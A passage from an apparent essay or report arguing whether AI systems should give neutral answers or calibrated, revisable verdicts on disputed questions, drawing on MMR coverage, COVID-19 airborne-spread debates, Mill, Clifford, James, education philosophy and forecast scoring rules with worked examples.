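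It is less certain whether that belief kept children from being vaccinated. In *Journalists and jabs* (2004), Speers and Lewis compared what people believed about the evidence with the vaccine they would choose for a child. Their April figures imply that roughly 72% of those who knew the evidence was against a link would have chosen MMR, compared with about 50% of those who thought the evidence was equal and about 36% of those who thought it supported a link. People who thought the evidence was equal were therefore less willing to use the vaccine, but for many of them the choice was hypothetical, and some may have distrusted the vaccine first and let that shape how they judged the evidence.

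The timing also counts against blaming the coverage of 2002. The largest annual fall, of 3.3 percentage points, was among children who turned two between April 2001 and March 2002. They were due their first dose at about 12 months, so most of their parents had to decide before *Panorama* aired. Earlier coverage may have influenced those parents. Lewis and Speers cite research by Ramsay and colleagues, who found that the public thought MMR less safe after heavy coverage in October 2000 and March 2001, and safer again once the coverage declined.

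Much of the coverage of MMR wasn't balanced. The Sun and the Daily Mail, Britain's two most popular daily papers, campaigned for single vaccines. Of the parents whom journalists quoted, 67% opposed MMR and 13% supported it, at a time when about 84% of children were getting it. *Mitigating Vaccine Hesitancy and Building Trust to Prevent Future Measles Outbreaks* reports that vaccination in South Wales fell significantly further in the area served by the South Wales Evening Post, after that paper spent three months questioning MMR. This is some of the best evidence that newspapers changed what parents did, but it concerns a campaign against the vaccine, not balanced reporting.

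Other causes had little to do with how reporters weighed the science. During the BSE (mad cow disease) crisis, ministers had wrongly assured the public that British beef was safe, so journalists were reluctant to believe official assurances again. Wakefield employed a public relations adviser, and campaign groups put journalists in touch with parents with moving stories. *Dynamic Modeling of Vaccinating Behavior as a Function of Individual Beliefs* lists parents' own reasons, which included adverse publicity but also a lack of unbiased information from health professionals and a fear that family doctors were promoting the vaccine for personal reasons. Measles was rare by then, so refusing the vaccine must have seemed to carry little risk.

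Even the professional press was divided on whether the MMR vaccine was safe. In *Reporting of MMR evidence in professional publications*, Hilton, Hunt and colleagues (2009) found 264 comment pieces in British medical and nursing journals that referred to evidence of the vaccine's safety, and rated about 45% of them as negative, neutral or mixed on that question.

Tony Blair, the prime minister, refused to say whether his baby son Leo had had the vaccine, calling it a private matter. In October, 70% of those surveyed knew of his refusal, about three times as many as knew where the evidence pointed. Hargreaves and colleagues argue that if Leo had had the vaccine, keeping quiet was a mistake for public health, because people could suppose that Blair had looked at the evidence and decided against the vaccine. His silence, which people took as information, is probably the closest thing in the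 affair to a withheld conclusion.

Balanced reporting therefore explains much of what the British public came to believe about the evidence. It also explains some of the fall in vaccination, though nobody has measured how much.

### Does the charge of false balance assume its own verdict?

Defenders of neutrality reasonably reply that an answer is falsely balanced only if the evidence strongly favours one side, and somebody has to decide that it does. A developer that can't be trusted to decide who is right about vaccines can't be trusted to decide that the evidence is one-sided either. Critics who accuse a neutral AI of false balance are therefore assuming an answer to the question in dispute.

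The Cardiff research is open to this complaint. Speers and Lewis asked whether people's worries about MMR reflected what most scientists thought at the time, not whether the worries were right. Anyone who had applied that test in March 2020 would have accused a journalist of false balance for giving aerosol scientists as much space as WHO. Hindsight can also make old evidence look stronger than it was. When British coverage peaked in February 2002, several studies had failed to find a link, but the first very large Danish study, covering more than half a million children, did not appear until that November.

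But the defender of neutrality also relies on developers' judgment. A developer who has an AI stay neutral on whether vaccines cause autism, but state plainly that the Earth is round, must already have decided that the first question is open and the second isn't. If developers are too fallible to recognise when evidence strongly favours one side, they are too fallible to make that decision. They could rely on opinion polls instead, but then anyone with money for advertising could change which questions the AI treats as open. So the circularity reply can't show that neutrality is safer.

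Part of the reply still holds. A critic who alleges false balance has to show what the evidence was at the time, and can't simply point to a majority of experts. Reporters in 2002 could not have known that Wakefield's data were fabricated, but they could have known that his paper described only 12 children and that its findings concerned the measles virus, not the vaccine. Speers and Lewis found that few reporters explained either the study or its limits.

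The reply also holds when the evidence is mixed. Recognizing that a question is open is often easier than judging which answer is slightly better supported, as with the origin of COVID-19. A developer that doubts its own judgment therefore has good reason to trust itself to call such a question open but not to pick a side. That reason disappears when the evidence is overwhelming, because anyone who can see that the evidence is lopsided can also see which answer it supports.

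### Is a misstatement worse than an omission?

A defender may accept that neutral answers leave some people in error and still prefer them, believing that telling someone a falsehood is worse than failing to correct one. Many people share this intuition, and it has some merit. A wrong verdict can mislead people who had no view before they asked, and the developer loses some of the trust it needs when it is right.

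This is an argument about how much worse, and a little arithmetic helps. Let *p* be the chance that a verdict is right. Let *M* be the harm of giving a wrong verdict and *O* the harm of withholding a right one, both added up over everyone who asks. Giving the verdict risks an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *M*. Staying neutral risks *p* × *O*. The verdict does less harm on average when

*M* / *O* < *p* / (1 − *p*)

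If a verdict has a 60% chance of being right, a misstatement only has to be more than 1.5 times as harmful as an omission for neutrality to do less harm. At 90% it has to be more than nine times as harmful, and at 99% more than 99 times. Someone who thinks misstatements are ten times as harmful should therefore want verdicts only above about 91%. The intuition that misstatements are worse justifies a high threshold for giving verdicts, but not a rule against them, unless misstatements are infinitely worse. These percentages also have to be the rate at which verdicts are actually right, which may be well below the developer's confidence.

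The comparison also assumes that a neutral answer leaves people's beliefs unchanged, which is doubtful for balanced answers. Between the two MMR surveys, the share of people who thought the evidence was equal on both sides rose by 14 percentage points, but the share who thought it supported Wakefield fell by only 5. Most of the increase must therefore have come from a fall in the share who knew the right answer or gave none. If the coverage was responsible, it drew some people away from the truth, which is much closer to misstatement than to omission.

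Even a real omission can be serious when somebody has asked a direct question. Few people would excuse a pharmacist who knew that two drugs were dangerous together but told a customer who asked that opinions differed. A developer may fear misstatements more than omissions because journalists can quote them and lawyers can sue over them, but those risks fall on the developer rather than the reader.

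### Reporting how experts divide

The most practical reply is that an AI can avoid false balance without giving a verdict. It could report only that nearly all researchers who have studied vaccines and autism reject a link, and that a few dissent. Oreskes and Conway recommend something similar to journalists, arguing that if 99% of scientists agree that tobacco is harmful, it is fair to mention the other 1% as long as readers learn that it is only 1%.

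Reporting how experts divide would answer much of the objection. A reader who knows that they divide 99 to 1 has no reason to infer that the evidence is evenly balanced, and someone with a mistaken belief has a reason to doubt it. An industry that wanted a neutral answer would have to persuade scientists as well as the public. Outsiders can also check the claim about experts. The claim is hardly neutral in effect, since most readers will take "nearly all researchers reject this" as a verdict, but a developer that cares mainly about trust may find it easier to defend.

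Britain's experience with MMR gives some reason to doubt that readers will notice a statement about the weight of evidence. In February 2002 a BBC report contrasted the "vast array of medical experts" who were convinced MMR was safe with Wakefield, who had the vocal support of a minority of parents. Hargreaves and colleagues think people heard only that there were two bodies of evidence. But they didn't test that report on its own, and its audience had seen plenty of other coverage that left out the weight of evidence. Someone who asks an AI about vaccines reads a single answer to their own question, so a sentence on the weight of evidence may well influence them more than it influenced the BBC's audience.

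A developer whose AI reports expert opinion also has to decide who the experts are. In March 2020, a large majority of infection-control specialists would have rejected the idea of airborne spread, while aerosol scientists would have answered very differently. An AI that reported the infection-control specialists' view would have misled its readers almost as badly as WHO's tweet did. Describing the specialists' evidence as well would have been better, because it was much weaker than their agreement suggested.

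## The view that fallibility calls for calibrated, revisable verdicts

Defenders of neutral AI and their critics agree that developers make mistakes. A third view holds that someone who may be wrong should say how sure they are, show their evidence, and change their answer when better evidence arrives. On this view, fallibility alone supports neither a rule of neutrality nor flat verdicts. Philosophers worked out most of the argument for this view long before chatbots, in disputes about what governments may ban and what teachers may teach.

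### Mill's answer to the censor

In the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argues that anyone who silences a discussion assumes their own infallibility. He then takes up an objection from people who want to ban harmful opinions. They point out that governments are fallible in everything they do. Governments have levied bad taxes and fought unjust wars, yet nobody concludes that they should levy no taxes and fight no wars. If people never acted on opinions that might be wrong, they would leave all their duties undone. The objectors conclude that fallibility should not stop a government from suppressing an opinion it honestly believes to be dangerous.

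Mill accepts that fallible people have to act on their judgment, but he denies that this justifies banning opinions they think are false. Presuming an opinion true because it has survived every opportunity to refute it is very different from presuming it true to prevent its refutation. He argues that people are entitled to act on an opinion because others remain free to dispute it, so a government that forbids dispute removes its own grounds for confidence.

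Mill objects to deciding a question for other people "without allowing them to hear what can be said on the contrary side", not to feeling sure of the answer. By this test, a developer doesn't assume infallibility if its AI says that vaccines almost certainly do not cause autism and explains what believers in a link rely on. Facebook did assume it when it deleted posts calling COVID-19 man-made. A flat verdict is harder to classify, because it doesn't stop anyone from disagreeing but also doesn't tell the reader what the other side says.

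Mill also expects anyone who gives verdicts to keep them open to correction. Facts and arguments can correct a mistake only if somebody presents them, so people can rely on a judgment "only when the means of setting it right are kept constantly at hand". Even the best-supported beliefs have no safeguard except "a standing invitation to the whole world to prove them unfounded". His example was Newton's physics, which people could trust as much as they did only because anyone could question it. Half a century after Mill wrote, Einstein showed that Newton's laws were an approximation.

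Newton's critics could publish their objections, and other physicists would read them. An AI answers each person in private, so a reader who spots a mistake has no audience and may have no way to reach anyone who could fix it. A developer that wants to rely on Mill's argument has to set up a way for people to challenge the AI's answers.

### Raz on fallibility and Barry on scepticism

In "Liberalism, Scepticism and Democracy" (1989), the legal and political philosopher Joseph Raz distinguished fallibility from scepticism. A person can admit that any of their beliefs may be false and still have good reasons for holding them, whereas a sceptic denies that the reasons are good enough. Fallibility gives people a reason to check their work and to build in safeguards where mistakes would do serious harm, but not to stop acting on their beliefs, because the decision to hold back also rests on a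 judgment that may be wrong.

A minister deciding whether to evacuate a valley below an old dam may be wrong whether she moves people out or leaves them there, so the thought "I may be wrong" can't help her choose. She needs to know the state of the dam and how much harm each mistake would do. The general fact that engineers are fallible doesn't give her a specific reason to distrust their report on this dam, but she would have one if they had misjudged the last three dams they inspected.

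Other philosophers have tried to get neutrality out of something stronger than fallibility. In *Justice as Impartiality* (1995), the political theorist Brian Barry argued from scepticism that a constitution should not favour any one conception of the good, meaning a view, often a religious one, of what makes a life worth living. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can be certain enough of a conception of the good to justify imposing it on people who reject it.
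2. People who reject it therefore have reasonable grounds to object to a constitution built on it.
3. A just constitution is one to which nobody could reasonably object.
4. So a just constitution is neutral between conceptions of the good.

The first premise is only that people's certainty about their religion or way of life falls short of what imposing it on others would require. It does not imply that every religion or way of life is false, or that people should be less devoted to their own. Barry's neutrality is also narrow. *Liberty, neutrality, equity*, a Times Higher Education review of the book, explains that he excluded conceptions of the good only from the design of the constitution and let citizens vote on the basis of them.

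Critics replied that Barry's scepticism also undermines the neutral principle. Many people reject neutrality, including believers who think a state ought to honour God, and a neutral constitution is imposed on them. If imposing something requires near-certainty, Barry needs near-certainty about his third premise, and philosophers disagree about justice at least as much as about the good life. He could say that principles of justice need less certainty or have better support, but then he has to compare the support for different claims, and some claims about the good may turn out to have enough.

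In "Facing Diversity" (1990), Raz had made a related complaint about John Rawls, that a philosopher who declines to call his theory of justice true still has to recommend it as the right one. The philosopher of education John Tillson later made a similar argument against public reason liberalism, the view that the state should act only on grounds that reasonable citizens can accept. In *On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling* (2023), he argues that this view either has absurd consequences or must undermine itself to avoid them.

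A developer who applied Barry's argument to factual questions would face the same problem. If doubt is enough to rule out "vaccines do not cause autism", it is also enough to rule out "people are better off without a verdict on vaccines", for which there is much less evidence. The argument also fits chatbots poorly because Barry was writing about what a state may force on people, while users are free to disagree with a chatbot's verdict.

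### Avoiding error and gaining truth

Neutrality appeals to people who think that believing something false is the worst mistake an inquirer can make. Their usual spokesman is the mathematician W. K. Clifford, who argued in "The Ethics of Belief" (1877) that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. He imagined a shipowner who has doubts about an old ship, talks himself out of them, sends it to sea full of emigrants, and collects the insurance when it sinks. Clifford thought the man would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, because his evidence gave him no right to believe it was safe.

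William James, the American psychologist and philosopher, answered Clifford in "The Will to Believe" (1896). James said that people who want knowledge have two aims, to believe what is true and to avoid believing what is false, and that these can conflict. Someone who believed nothing would avoid all error but know nothing. James compared Clifford to a general who tells his soldiers that it is better to stay out of battle forever than to risk a single wound. How much weight to give each aim is a choice, and a person who always puts avoiding error first has made that choice, perhaps without noticing.

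A neutral AI follows the general's advice, but neither Clifford nor James really supports the rules that people might draw from their work. Clifford condemned belief on insufficient evidence, which is no reason to suspend judgment when the evidence is ample. He also thought people often have a duty to act on probabilities before they have enough evidence to believe. His shipowner needed to have the ship inspected, and a passenger who asked whether it was sound would have needed a better answer than that opinions differed. James defended believing ahead of the evidence only where the choice is momentous, can't wait, and can't be settled by evidence. He thought people could wait on most scientific questions, and nothing in his essay would justify a bold verdict on the origin of COVID-19.

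Both men wrote mainly about whether to believe something, as if belief were all or nothing. Stating a degree of confidence eases the conflict between the two aims. An AI that gives a claim a 70% chance of being true tells the reader what the evidence supports and warns that the claim may be false. Some conflict remains, because somebody still has to decide how heavily to penalise a confident mistake. Statisticians set that penalty through the scoring rules they use to grade forecasts.

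### Controversial questions in the classroom

Teachers face the developer's problem on a smaller scale, and philosophers of education have argued about it for half a century. *Alasdair MacIntyre and Contemporary Capacity for the Epistemic Criterion* (Bertucio, 2016) traces the main positions. Charles Bailey proposed in 1971 that a teacher should treat a question as controversial whenever a number of people disagree about it. This rule, which became known as the behavioural criterion, would make it an open question whether the Holocaust happened, because some people deny it. Robert Dearden answered in 1981 with the epistemic criterion, under which a question is controversial only if people can hold contrary views on it without those views being contrary to reason.

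Michael Hand gave the epistemic criterion its best-known defence in 2008. He distinguished directive teaching, which aims to persuade pupils that a claim is true or false, from non-directive teaching, which aims only at understanding. He argued that teachers should be directive where the evidence is decisive and non-directive elsewhere. If they stayed neutral on every disputed question, pupils would learn that agreement, rather than evidence or argument, entitles people to their beliefs. His argument resembles the charge that neutral AI rewards anyone who can manufacture a dispute, but Hand worried about what pupils learn about reasoning as well as about the world.

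Bryan Warnick and Spencer Smith doubted that pupils would draw Hand's lesson. In a 2014 article, they argued that learning to be rational has many sides, and that the state of the evidence on a question doesn't determine how a teacher should handle it. Tillson (2017), in *When to Teach for Belief*, quotes their example of a teacher who sets a maths problem and withholds the answer. The pupils understand that the teacher wants them to find the answer, and don't conclude that there is none.

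Tillson accepts this point, and it is a good one about classrooms, but it does much less to justify neutrality in an AI. Pupils can tell that they aren't given the answer because they have been set an exercise. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to take leftover antibiotics hasn't asked for an exercise and can't explain the missing answer that way. A tutoring program that makes a student work through a problem would be an exception.

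Warnick and Smith proposed "soft-directive" teaching as an alternative to choosing between persuasion and neutrality. The teacher says which position seems most reasonable and why, then asks the class to think carefully about how it might be wrong. This comes close to a revisable verdict, though the teacher doesn't promise to revise it.

Tillson objects that the method treats all claims alike. A teacher who used it for every topic would present the claim that dinosaurs existed in the same way as the claim that an asteroid killed them. Pupils would then be equally confident in both, although the second is much less certain. Tillson wants a clear line between claims that experts regard as settled and claims they don't, while still admitting that even the best-supported claims could be wrong. Stating a degree of confidence would allow finer distinctions than a single line, such as between probable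 and nearly certain claims.

| Rule | Do vaccines cause autism? | How did COVID-19 begin? |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural criterion | Neutral answer | Neutral answer |
| Epistemic criterion | Verdict | Neutral answer |
| Soft-directive teaching | Verdict, open to challenge | Verdict if the teacher has one, open to challenge |
| Calibrated, revisable verdict | Verdict with very high confidence | Both main hypotheses, with little confidence in either |

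Tillson also criticizes Hand's definition of directive teaching, which depends on what the teacher intends. On that definition, two teachers could say the same words, yet only one would be acting properly. He would rather look at what teachers do, such as which answers they mark wrong, what they nod at, and when they say "we believe". This seems plainly better for AI, since a reader sees only the words on the screen.

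Tillson's own case for the epistemic criterion covers "momentous" claims, meaning those where being misinformed does serious damage. He imagines a world in which only doctors know that smoking causes cancer. A heavy smoker learns that he has lung cancer and protests that nobody told him about the risk. "You never asked," says the doctor. Tillson thinks that anyone who knew had a duty to tell others. The duty is surely no weaker when the smoker does ask, as a person typing the question into a chatbot does. Tillson says he is unsure how far his criterion applies outside teaching. A company doesn't take on a teacher's responsibilities merely by selling software, but the smoker's complaint doesn't depend on the doctor being a teacher.

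The epistemic criterion's weak point is the phrase "contrary to reason". David Archard objected that people can rationally dispute whether a reason is good or bad. Bertucio goes further, arguing that people who call a question closed are often only stating their own camp's assumptions, so in practice the majority, or the loudest, will decide. Most of his examples are moral, such as same-sex marriage and euthanasia, and he concedes that the criterion causes comparatively little trouble on empirical questions. Hand's *Revisited* (2025) surveys the objections to his article and tries to rebut one of them.

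### Evidence about one's own reliability

The philosopher David Christensen describes a hospital doctor who diagnoses a patient, prescribes a drug, and then learns from a nurse that she herself has been awake for 36 hours. People in her condition make mistakes, so she should be less sure of the diagnosis until she has checked it, even though she has learned nothing new about the patient. Philosophers call evidence about the reliability of one's own judgment higher-order evidence. The minister's engineers' record of misjudging three dams is another example.

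Some arithmetic shows how much confidence the doctor should lose. Suppose there are two possible diagnoses, equally likely before she examined the patient. Let *c* be the confidence her evidence supports if her reasoning was sound, and *h* the chance that it was. If her reasoning was unsound, assume that her answer is worth no more than a coin toss. Then

confidence = *h* × *c* + (1 − *h*) × ½

which can also be written as

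confidence = ½ + *h* × (*c* − ½)

Doubt about her reasoning moves her confidence closer to 50%. Her confidence reaches 50% only if *h* is zero, meaning that her judgment on such cases is no better than chance.

| Chance the reasoning is sound | Where the evidence supports 99% | Where the evidence supports 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99% | 60% |
| 90% | 94% | 59% |
| 50% | about 75% | 55% |
| 0% | 50% | 50% |

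A developer that thought there was a one-in-ten chance it had badly misread the vaccine studies should therefore lower its confidence from 99% to about 94%, which is still a verdict. Presenting the question as evenly balanced would imply that its reading of the studies was worthless. When an answer about the origin of COVID-19 ends up near the middle, this is mostly because the evidence is thin and only slightly because the developer doubts its own judgment.

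The lower figure can still affect what a developer does. Someone who thinks misstatements are ten times as harmful as omissions would want at least 91% confidence before giving a verdict. A one-in-ten chance of unsound reasoning keeps the vaccine verdict above that threshold, but a one-in-five chance lowers confidence to 89%, just below it. Self-doubt can therefore justify silence, but only when combined with a view about harms, and only if the alternative is an unqualified verdict, since an AI that says "about 89%" has already warned its readers that it could be wrong.

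The formula simplifies in ways that mostly don't help the neutralist. People with unsound judgment may do worse than a coin toss because a bias pushes them the same way each time, and a known bias is a reason to lean the other way. The right fallback is also not always 50%. Most suspected causes of any disease turn out not to be causes, so someone who had lost all faith in their reading of the vaccine studies would still have some reason to doubt a link.

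Disagreement can justify an even split in confidence. If two equally reliable doctors examine the same patient separately and reach opposite diagnoses, each should probably move to 50% confidence in their own diagnosis, because each is right half the time in such cases. This reasoning requires the two sides to be about equally reliable. Some defenders of neutrality seem to have it in mind when they point to public disputes, but the number of people on each side doesn't show that the sides are equally reliable.

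Agreement raises confidence by the same reasoning. If three people are each right 70% of the time on questions with two equally likely answers, and they agree without having influenced one another, the chance that they are right is about 93%. If two of them copied the third, the chance is still 70%. Tillson gives the example of a long sum that someone else works out separately with the same result. The infection-control specialists of March 2020 had nearly all learned the same doctrine about droplets, so their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement among as many independent experts would have been. Agreement between chatbots trained on much the same text should also count for less.

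Not all philosophers accept that the doctor should simply lower her confidence. Thomas Kelly argues that the original evidence still counts alongside the news about her sleep, so a doctor who reasoned well may have to lower her confidence less than one who reasoned badly. However, neither doctor can easily tell whether she reasoned well. On Kelly's view, a developer that had read the studies correctly would have even less reason to give a neutral answer.

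### What a calibrated, revisable verdict must contain

Four of the requirements concern the answer itself:

1. It makes a definite claim, one that later evidence could show to be false. "Vaccines may not be a major factor in autism" would survive almost any discovery.
2. It states a degree of confidence, in numbers or in words to which the developer has given fixed meanings, and that figure already allows for the developer's own record on questions of the kind.
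3. It gives the main evidence, including the best evidence on the other side.
4. It says what would change the verdict, and names something that researchers could actually find.

The developer has to meet the others:

5. It keeps dated copies of past verdicts and counts how many at each level of confidence proved true.
6. It gives outsiders a way to submit contrary evidence, changes the verdict when the evidence warrants it, and says publicly that it has done so.

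An answer that meets only the first four looks humble but is no easier to correct than an unqualified verdict. Researchers have to measure whether existing systems do any better.

In March 2020 an answer about COVID-19 that met the first four requirements might have run:

> The virus probably spreads mainly through droplets at close range. I am only about 65% confident, because few researchers have measured how much it spreads through the air, and one laboratory study this month found that it can survive there. Avoiding crowded, badly ventilated rooms is a sensible precaution. This answer should change if people catch the virus indoors without having been near anyone infected.

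The 65% figure is illustrative. This verdict favours the wrong conclusion, and a reader in a hurry might have remembered only the first sentence. But aerosol scientists can learn from the answer which outbreaks to look for, and the developer has committed to respond if they find them. Morawska's group, by contrast, had to persuade an organisation that had never said what evidence would change its position.

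On a question as open as the origin of COVID-19, a calibrated answer may differ from a good neutral one by little more than a sentence. A developer should say that the evidence doesn't justify leaning toward any hypothesis, how strongly it supports each one, and which missing records would help most, such as the laboratory staff's health records.

### The institution that marks its own work

A neutralist can accept all this for an ideal judge and still object to letting a company try it. The calculation depends on *h*, the chance that the developer's reasoning is sound, which the developer estimates itself. A blind spot that produces a wrong verdict is likely to inflate that estimate too. In March 2020, WHO's infection-control advisers would presumably have rated their own reliability on airborne spread highly, since at first they had no aerosol scientists among them to disagree. A developer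 that puts *h* at 95% when it is really 40% will announce 97% confidence in a verdict that deserves about 70%, while sincerely believing that it has allowed for its own fallibility.

The neutralist can cite Mill, who observed that everyone admits to being fallible, but few people take precautions against it or suspect that an opinion they feel very certain of might be wrong. When they doubt their own judgment, they rely on that of "the world", by which they mean their own party, church or class. It never troubles them that the same accidents that made a man a churchman in London would have made him a Buddhist in Peking. The staff of an AI company also have such a "world", so asking a colleague to check a verdict may only confirm what everyone there already thinks.

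A developer also stands to gain from one of the answers when its AI is asked whether chatbots harm teenagers or whether data centres raise electricity bills. It can favour that answer without lying, by setting a slightly higher bar for the unwelcome studies and describing the result as calibrated. A rule against verdicts leaves less room for this. Anyone can tell whether an answer contains a verdict by reading it, but reading the answer isn't enough to check a figure of 93%.

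Courts deal with a similar problem by recusal. A judge who owns shares in one of the companies before her steps aside rather than estimating her own bias and correcting for it. The rule works well because it doesn't depend on her assessment of her own bias, and because another judge hears the case. When an AI steps aside, the user may have nobody else to ask. The comparison therefore supports deferring to others on some questions, for example by quoting an independent body's findings on chatbots and teenagers instead of the developer's own. It gives much less support to silence on vaccines, where most developers have no obvious stake in the science.

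AI developers may well have a stake in keeping quiet about disputed questions. A company that wants customers on both sides of the vaccine dispute profits from offending neither, so a self-interested developer can abuse a policy of neutrality as well as a policy of giving verdicts.

The neutralist's reply does show that the fifth and sixth requirements can't be left to the developer alone. Someone outside the company must choose the test questions, keep the old answers and count how many were right, and critics need a way to get errors corrected that the company can't quietly remove. Until then, readers have only the developer's word that answers given with 99% confidence are right 99% of the time, and they have good reason to treat a 99% figure about vaccines as equally a claim about the company.

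## When a neutral answer does less damage than a verdict

If we knew how often a developer's verdicts were right and how long its mistakes lasted, we could work out whether neutral answers would do less damage. Even with invented figures, the calculation shows how accurate verdicts would have to be to be the safer choice, and which mistakes would do the most harm.

### How accurate a verdict has to be

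In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a way of grading weather forecasts that works just as well for verdicts. A true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0, and the penalty is the squared difference between that number and the stated confidence. A system that states 90% confidence in a claim gets a penalty of 0.01 if the claim is true and 0.81 if it is false.

Suppose that claims of some kind, such as claims about the side effects of drugs, are true with frequency *q*, and that an AI states confidence *r* in each of them. Then a share *q* of its verdicts lose (1 − *r*)² and the rest lose *r*², so the average loss is

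*q*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *q*)*r*² = (*r* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The term (*r* − *q*)² is the penalty for stating the wrong confidence, and it is zero if the system is calibrated. The term *q*(1 − *q*) reflects how uncertain such claims are, and rewording the answer does not reduce it. Statisticians call these terms calibration loss and refinement loss, according to the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021).

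Assume for now that a neutral answer leaves the reader thinking the chances are even. Its loss is then 0.25, whatever *q* is. A verdict does better exactly when *r* is closer to *q* than one half is. For any stated confidence above one half, this means that

*q* > (*r* + ½) / 2

A flat verdict has *r* = 1, so it must be right more than 75% of the time to do better than an even split. A wrong flat verdict has a squared error 0.75 higher than an even split's, and a right one has an error 0.25 lower, so squared error in effect counts a flat misstatement as three times as harmful as an omission.

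An AI that is right 90% of the time but claims 99% confidence loses 0.098 on average. Claiming 90% would have reduced that only to 0.09, and even the overconfident AI does far better than a neutral answer, which loses 0.25. An AI that is right 60% of the time but claims 95% confidence loses 0.363, so its readers would have been better off with an even split. If it had claimed 60%, it would have lost 0.24, slightly less than a neutral answer. A calibrated verdict never loses more than an even split, because its average loss, *q*(1 − *q*), is never above 0.25.

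Squared error penalises a false claim made with 99.9% confidence barely more than one made with 99%, although the speaker has in effect said that a mistake was ten times less likely. The main alternative, the logarithmic score, sets the penalty at minus the natural logarithm of the confidence that the system gave to whatever turned out to be true. The penalty for a mistake is then 2.3 at 90% confidence, 4.6 at 99%, and infinite at complete certainty. An even split always gets 0.693. On this score, the AI that is right 90% of the time but claims 99% has an average penalty of 0.470, compared with 0.325 if it had claimed 90%. The one that is right 60% of the time but claims 95% averages 1.229, nearly twice the penalty for a neutral answer.

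| Stated confidence | Accuracy needed to beat an even split (squared error) | Accuracy needed (logarithmic score) |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60% | 60% |
| 90% | 70% | 73% |
| 99% | 74.5% | 85% |
| 100% | 75% | 100% |

The right penalty probably varies with the subject. The logarithmic score seems better suited to questions about dangerous drug combinations than to questions about the height of a mountain. But both scores are strictly proper, as *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) explains, meaning a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the probability they actually believe. Counting right and wrong answers doesn't have this property, because it matters only which side of 50% the forecast falls on, so a developer that graded its AI that way would give it no reason to say 60% rather than 99%.

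The frequency *q* also depends on which claims the developer groups together. Suppose that half the disputed questions people ask are like the one about vaccines, and the AI's preferred answer is right 99% of the time. The other half are murkier, and it is right 60% of the time. Under squared error, the possible policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Neutral answers to everything | 0.250 |
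| Flat verdicts on everything | 0.205 |
| The same 79.5% confidence in every verdict | 0.163 |
| Flat verdicts on the clear questions, neutral answers to the murky ones | 0.130 |
| 99% confidence on the clear questions, 60% on the murky ones | 0.125 |

The AI that always claims 79.5% confidence is perfectly calibrated over the whole set, but it doesn't separate clear questions from murky ones. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) describes how statisticians measure this ability, called discrimination, separately from calibration. Here discrimination lowers the loss from 0.163 to 0.125. Once a developer can sort the questions, giving neutral answers to the murky ones adds very little loss. Dearden and Hand recommended roughly this approach to teachers. Without sorting, blanket neutrality is the worst policy in the table, though it would beat flat verdicts if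 murky questions made up more than about 62% of the total.

### Readers who already have a view

Most people who ask about a public dispute already lean one way, and a neutral answer may not change their view. If it doesn't, and *b* is the reader's confidence in the claim before asking, the expected loss from the neutral answer is (*b* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*) instead of 0.25. For a reader who would adopt the AI's confidence, *r*, the verdict does better when *r* is closer to *q* than *b* is.

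The next table shows the squared-error loss for the AI that is right 90% of the time and claims 99%. The last column gives the loss for a reader who moves only halfway towards the AI's figure.

| Reader's confidence beforehand | Neutral answer changes nothing | Reader adopts the verdict | Reader moves halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.580 | 0.098 | 0.183 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.098 | 0.114 |
| 85% | 0.093 | 0.098 | 0.090 |

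The verdict makes the reader at 20% much more accurate, but it leaves the reader at 85% slightly worse off than silence would, because that reader was already close to the right level of confidence and the AI pushes them past it. Discounting what the AI says protects readers somewhat from its overconfidence, but it also means that those who most need correcting learn less.

The case for a verdict depends partly on the audience. An overconfident AI can help a lot if a third of its readers are badly wrong, but if nearly all of them are already about right, it can help little and can do some damage. A developer usually doesn't know which audience it has, but a verdict that is close to calibrated can do little harm to readers who are already about right.

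As the MMR surveys suggested, balanced answers may change readers' beliefs. If a balanced answer moves everyone to 50%, a reader who started at 20% benefits, but the loss for a reader who started at 85% rises from 0.093 to 0.25.

### How long mistakes last

The scores treat a mistake that lasts a week like one that lasts a generation, so they miss entrenchment. Some assumed numbers can bring it in. Suppose 100 people ask about a disputed question:

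- Neutral answers leave 30 of them mistaken for 5 years, which makes 150 person-years of error.
- A right verdict leaves 10 mistaken for 5 years, or 50 person-years.
- A wrong verdict leaves 60 mistaken for *T* years, until somebody corrects it.

If a share *a* of verdicts are right, the two policies do equal damage when

50*a* + 60*T*(1 − *a*) = 150

At 95% accuracy, verdicts and neutral answers do equal damage when *T*, the time a wrong verdict lasts, is about 34 years. At 80% accuracy, the damage is equal at about 9 years, and at 60%, at exactly 5. Neutral answers do less damage only if wrong verdicts last longer than that.

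A developer can therefore make verdicts safer by raising accuracy or by correcting mistakes faster. Raising accuracy from 80% to 95% nearly quadruples the time a mistake can last before a neutral answer would have been better. At 80% accuracy, a developer that fixes its errors within 3 years causes 76 person-years of error on average, about half as much as neutral answers do.

*T* is an average, so one entrenched error can outweigh many quick corrections. Suppose the verdicts are 80% accurate and the developer corrects nine out of ten mistakes after a year, but the tenth lasts 91 years. The average is then 10 years, and neutral answers would have done less damage. This is the best form of the neutralist's worry about deference, since the mistakes that last longest will be those that nobody thinks to question.

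The numbers for neutral answers are just as disputable. Five years is optimistic if somebody is paying to keep the public divided. If neutral answers left 30 people mistaken for 10 years instead, the policies would tie at about 22 years for 80% accuracy, up from about 9. Wrong verdicts should also do less damage if they state a degree of confidence, because readers who have heard that a verdict may be wrong are less likely to cling to it. If calibrated verdicts left 12 people mistaken when right and 45 when wrong, the policies would tie at about 11 years for 80% accuracy and 41 years for 95%.

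The example gives an absurd result when mistakes are corrected quickly, because it counts mistaken beliefs but not lost trust. If developers corrected every wrong verdict within two years, the example would imply that even an AI that was always wrong causes less error than a neutral one. But people would soon stop believing that AI, and might stop believing better sources too.

### When everyone has the same source

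Suppose a million people ask a question, and any source they consult has a 10% chance of being wrong. If each person consults a separate source, and the sources err independently, about 100,000 people will be misled, almost certainly between 99,000 and 101,000. If they all consult the same AI, the expected number is still 100,000, but there is a 90% chance that it misleads nobody and a 10% chance that it misleads all of them.

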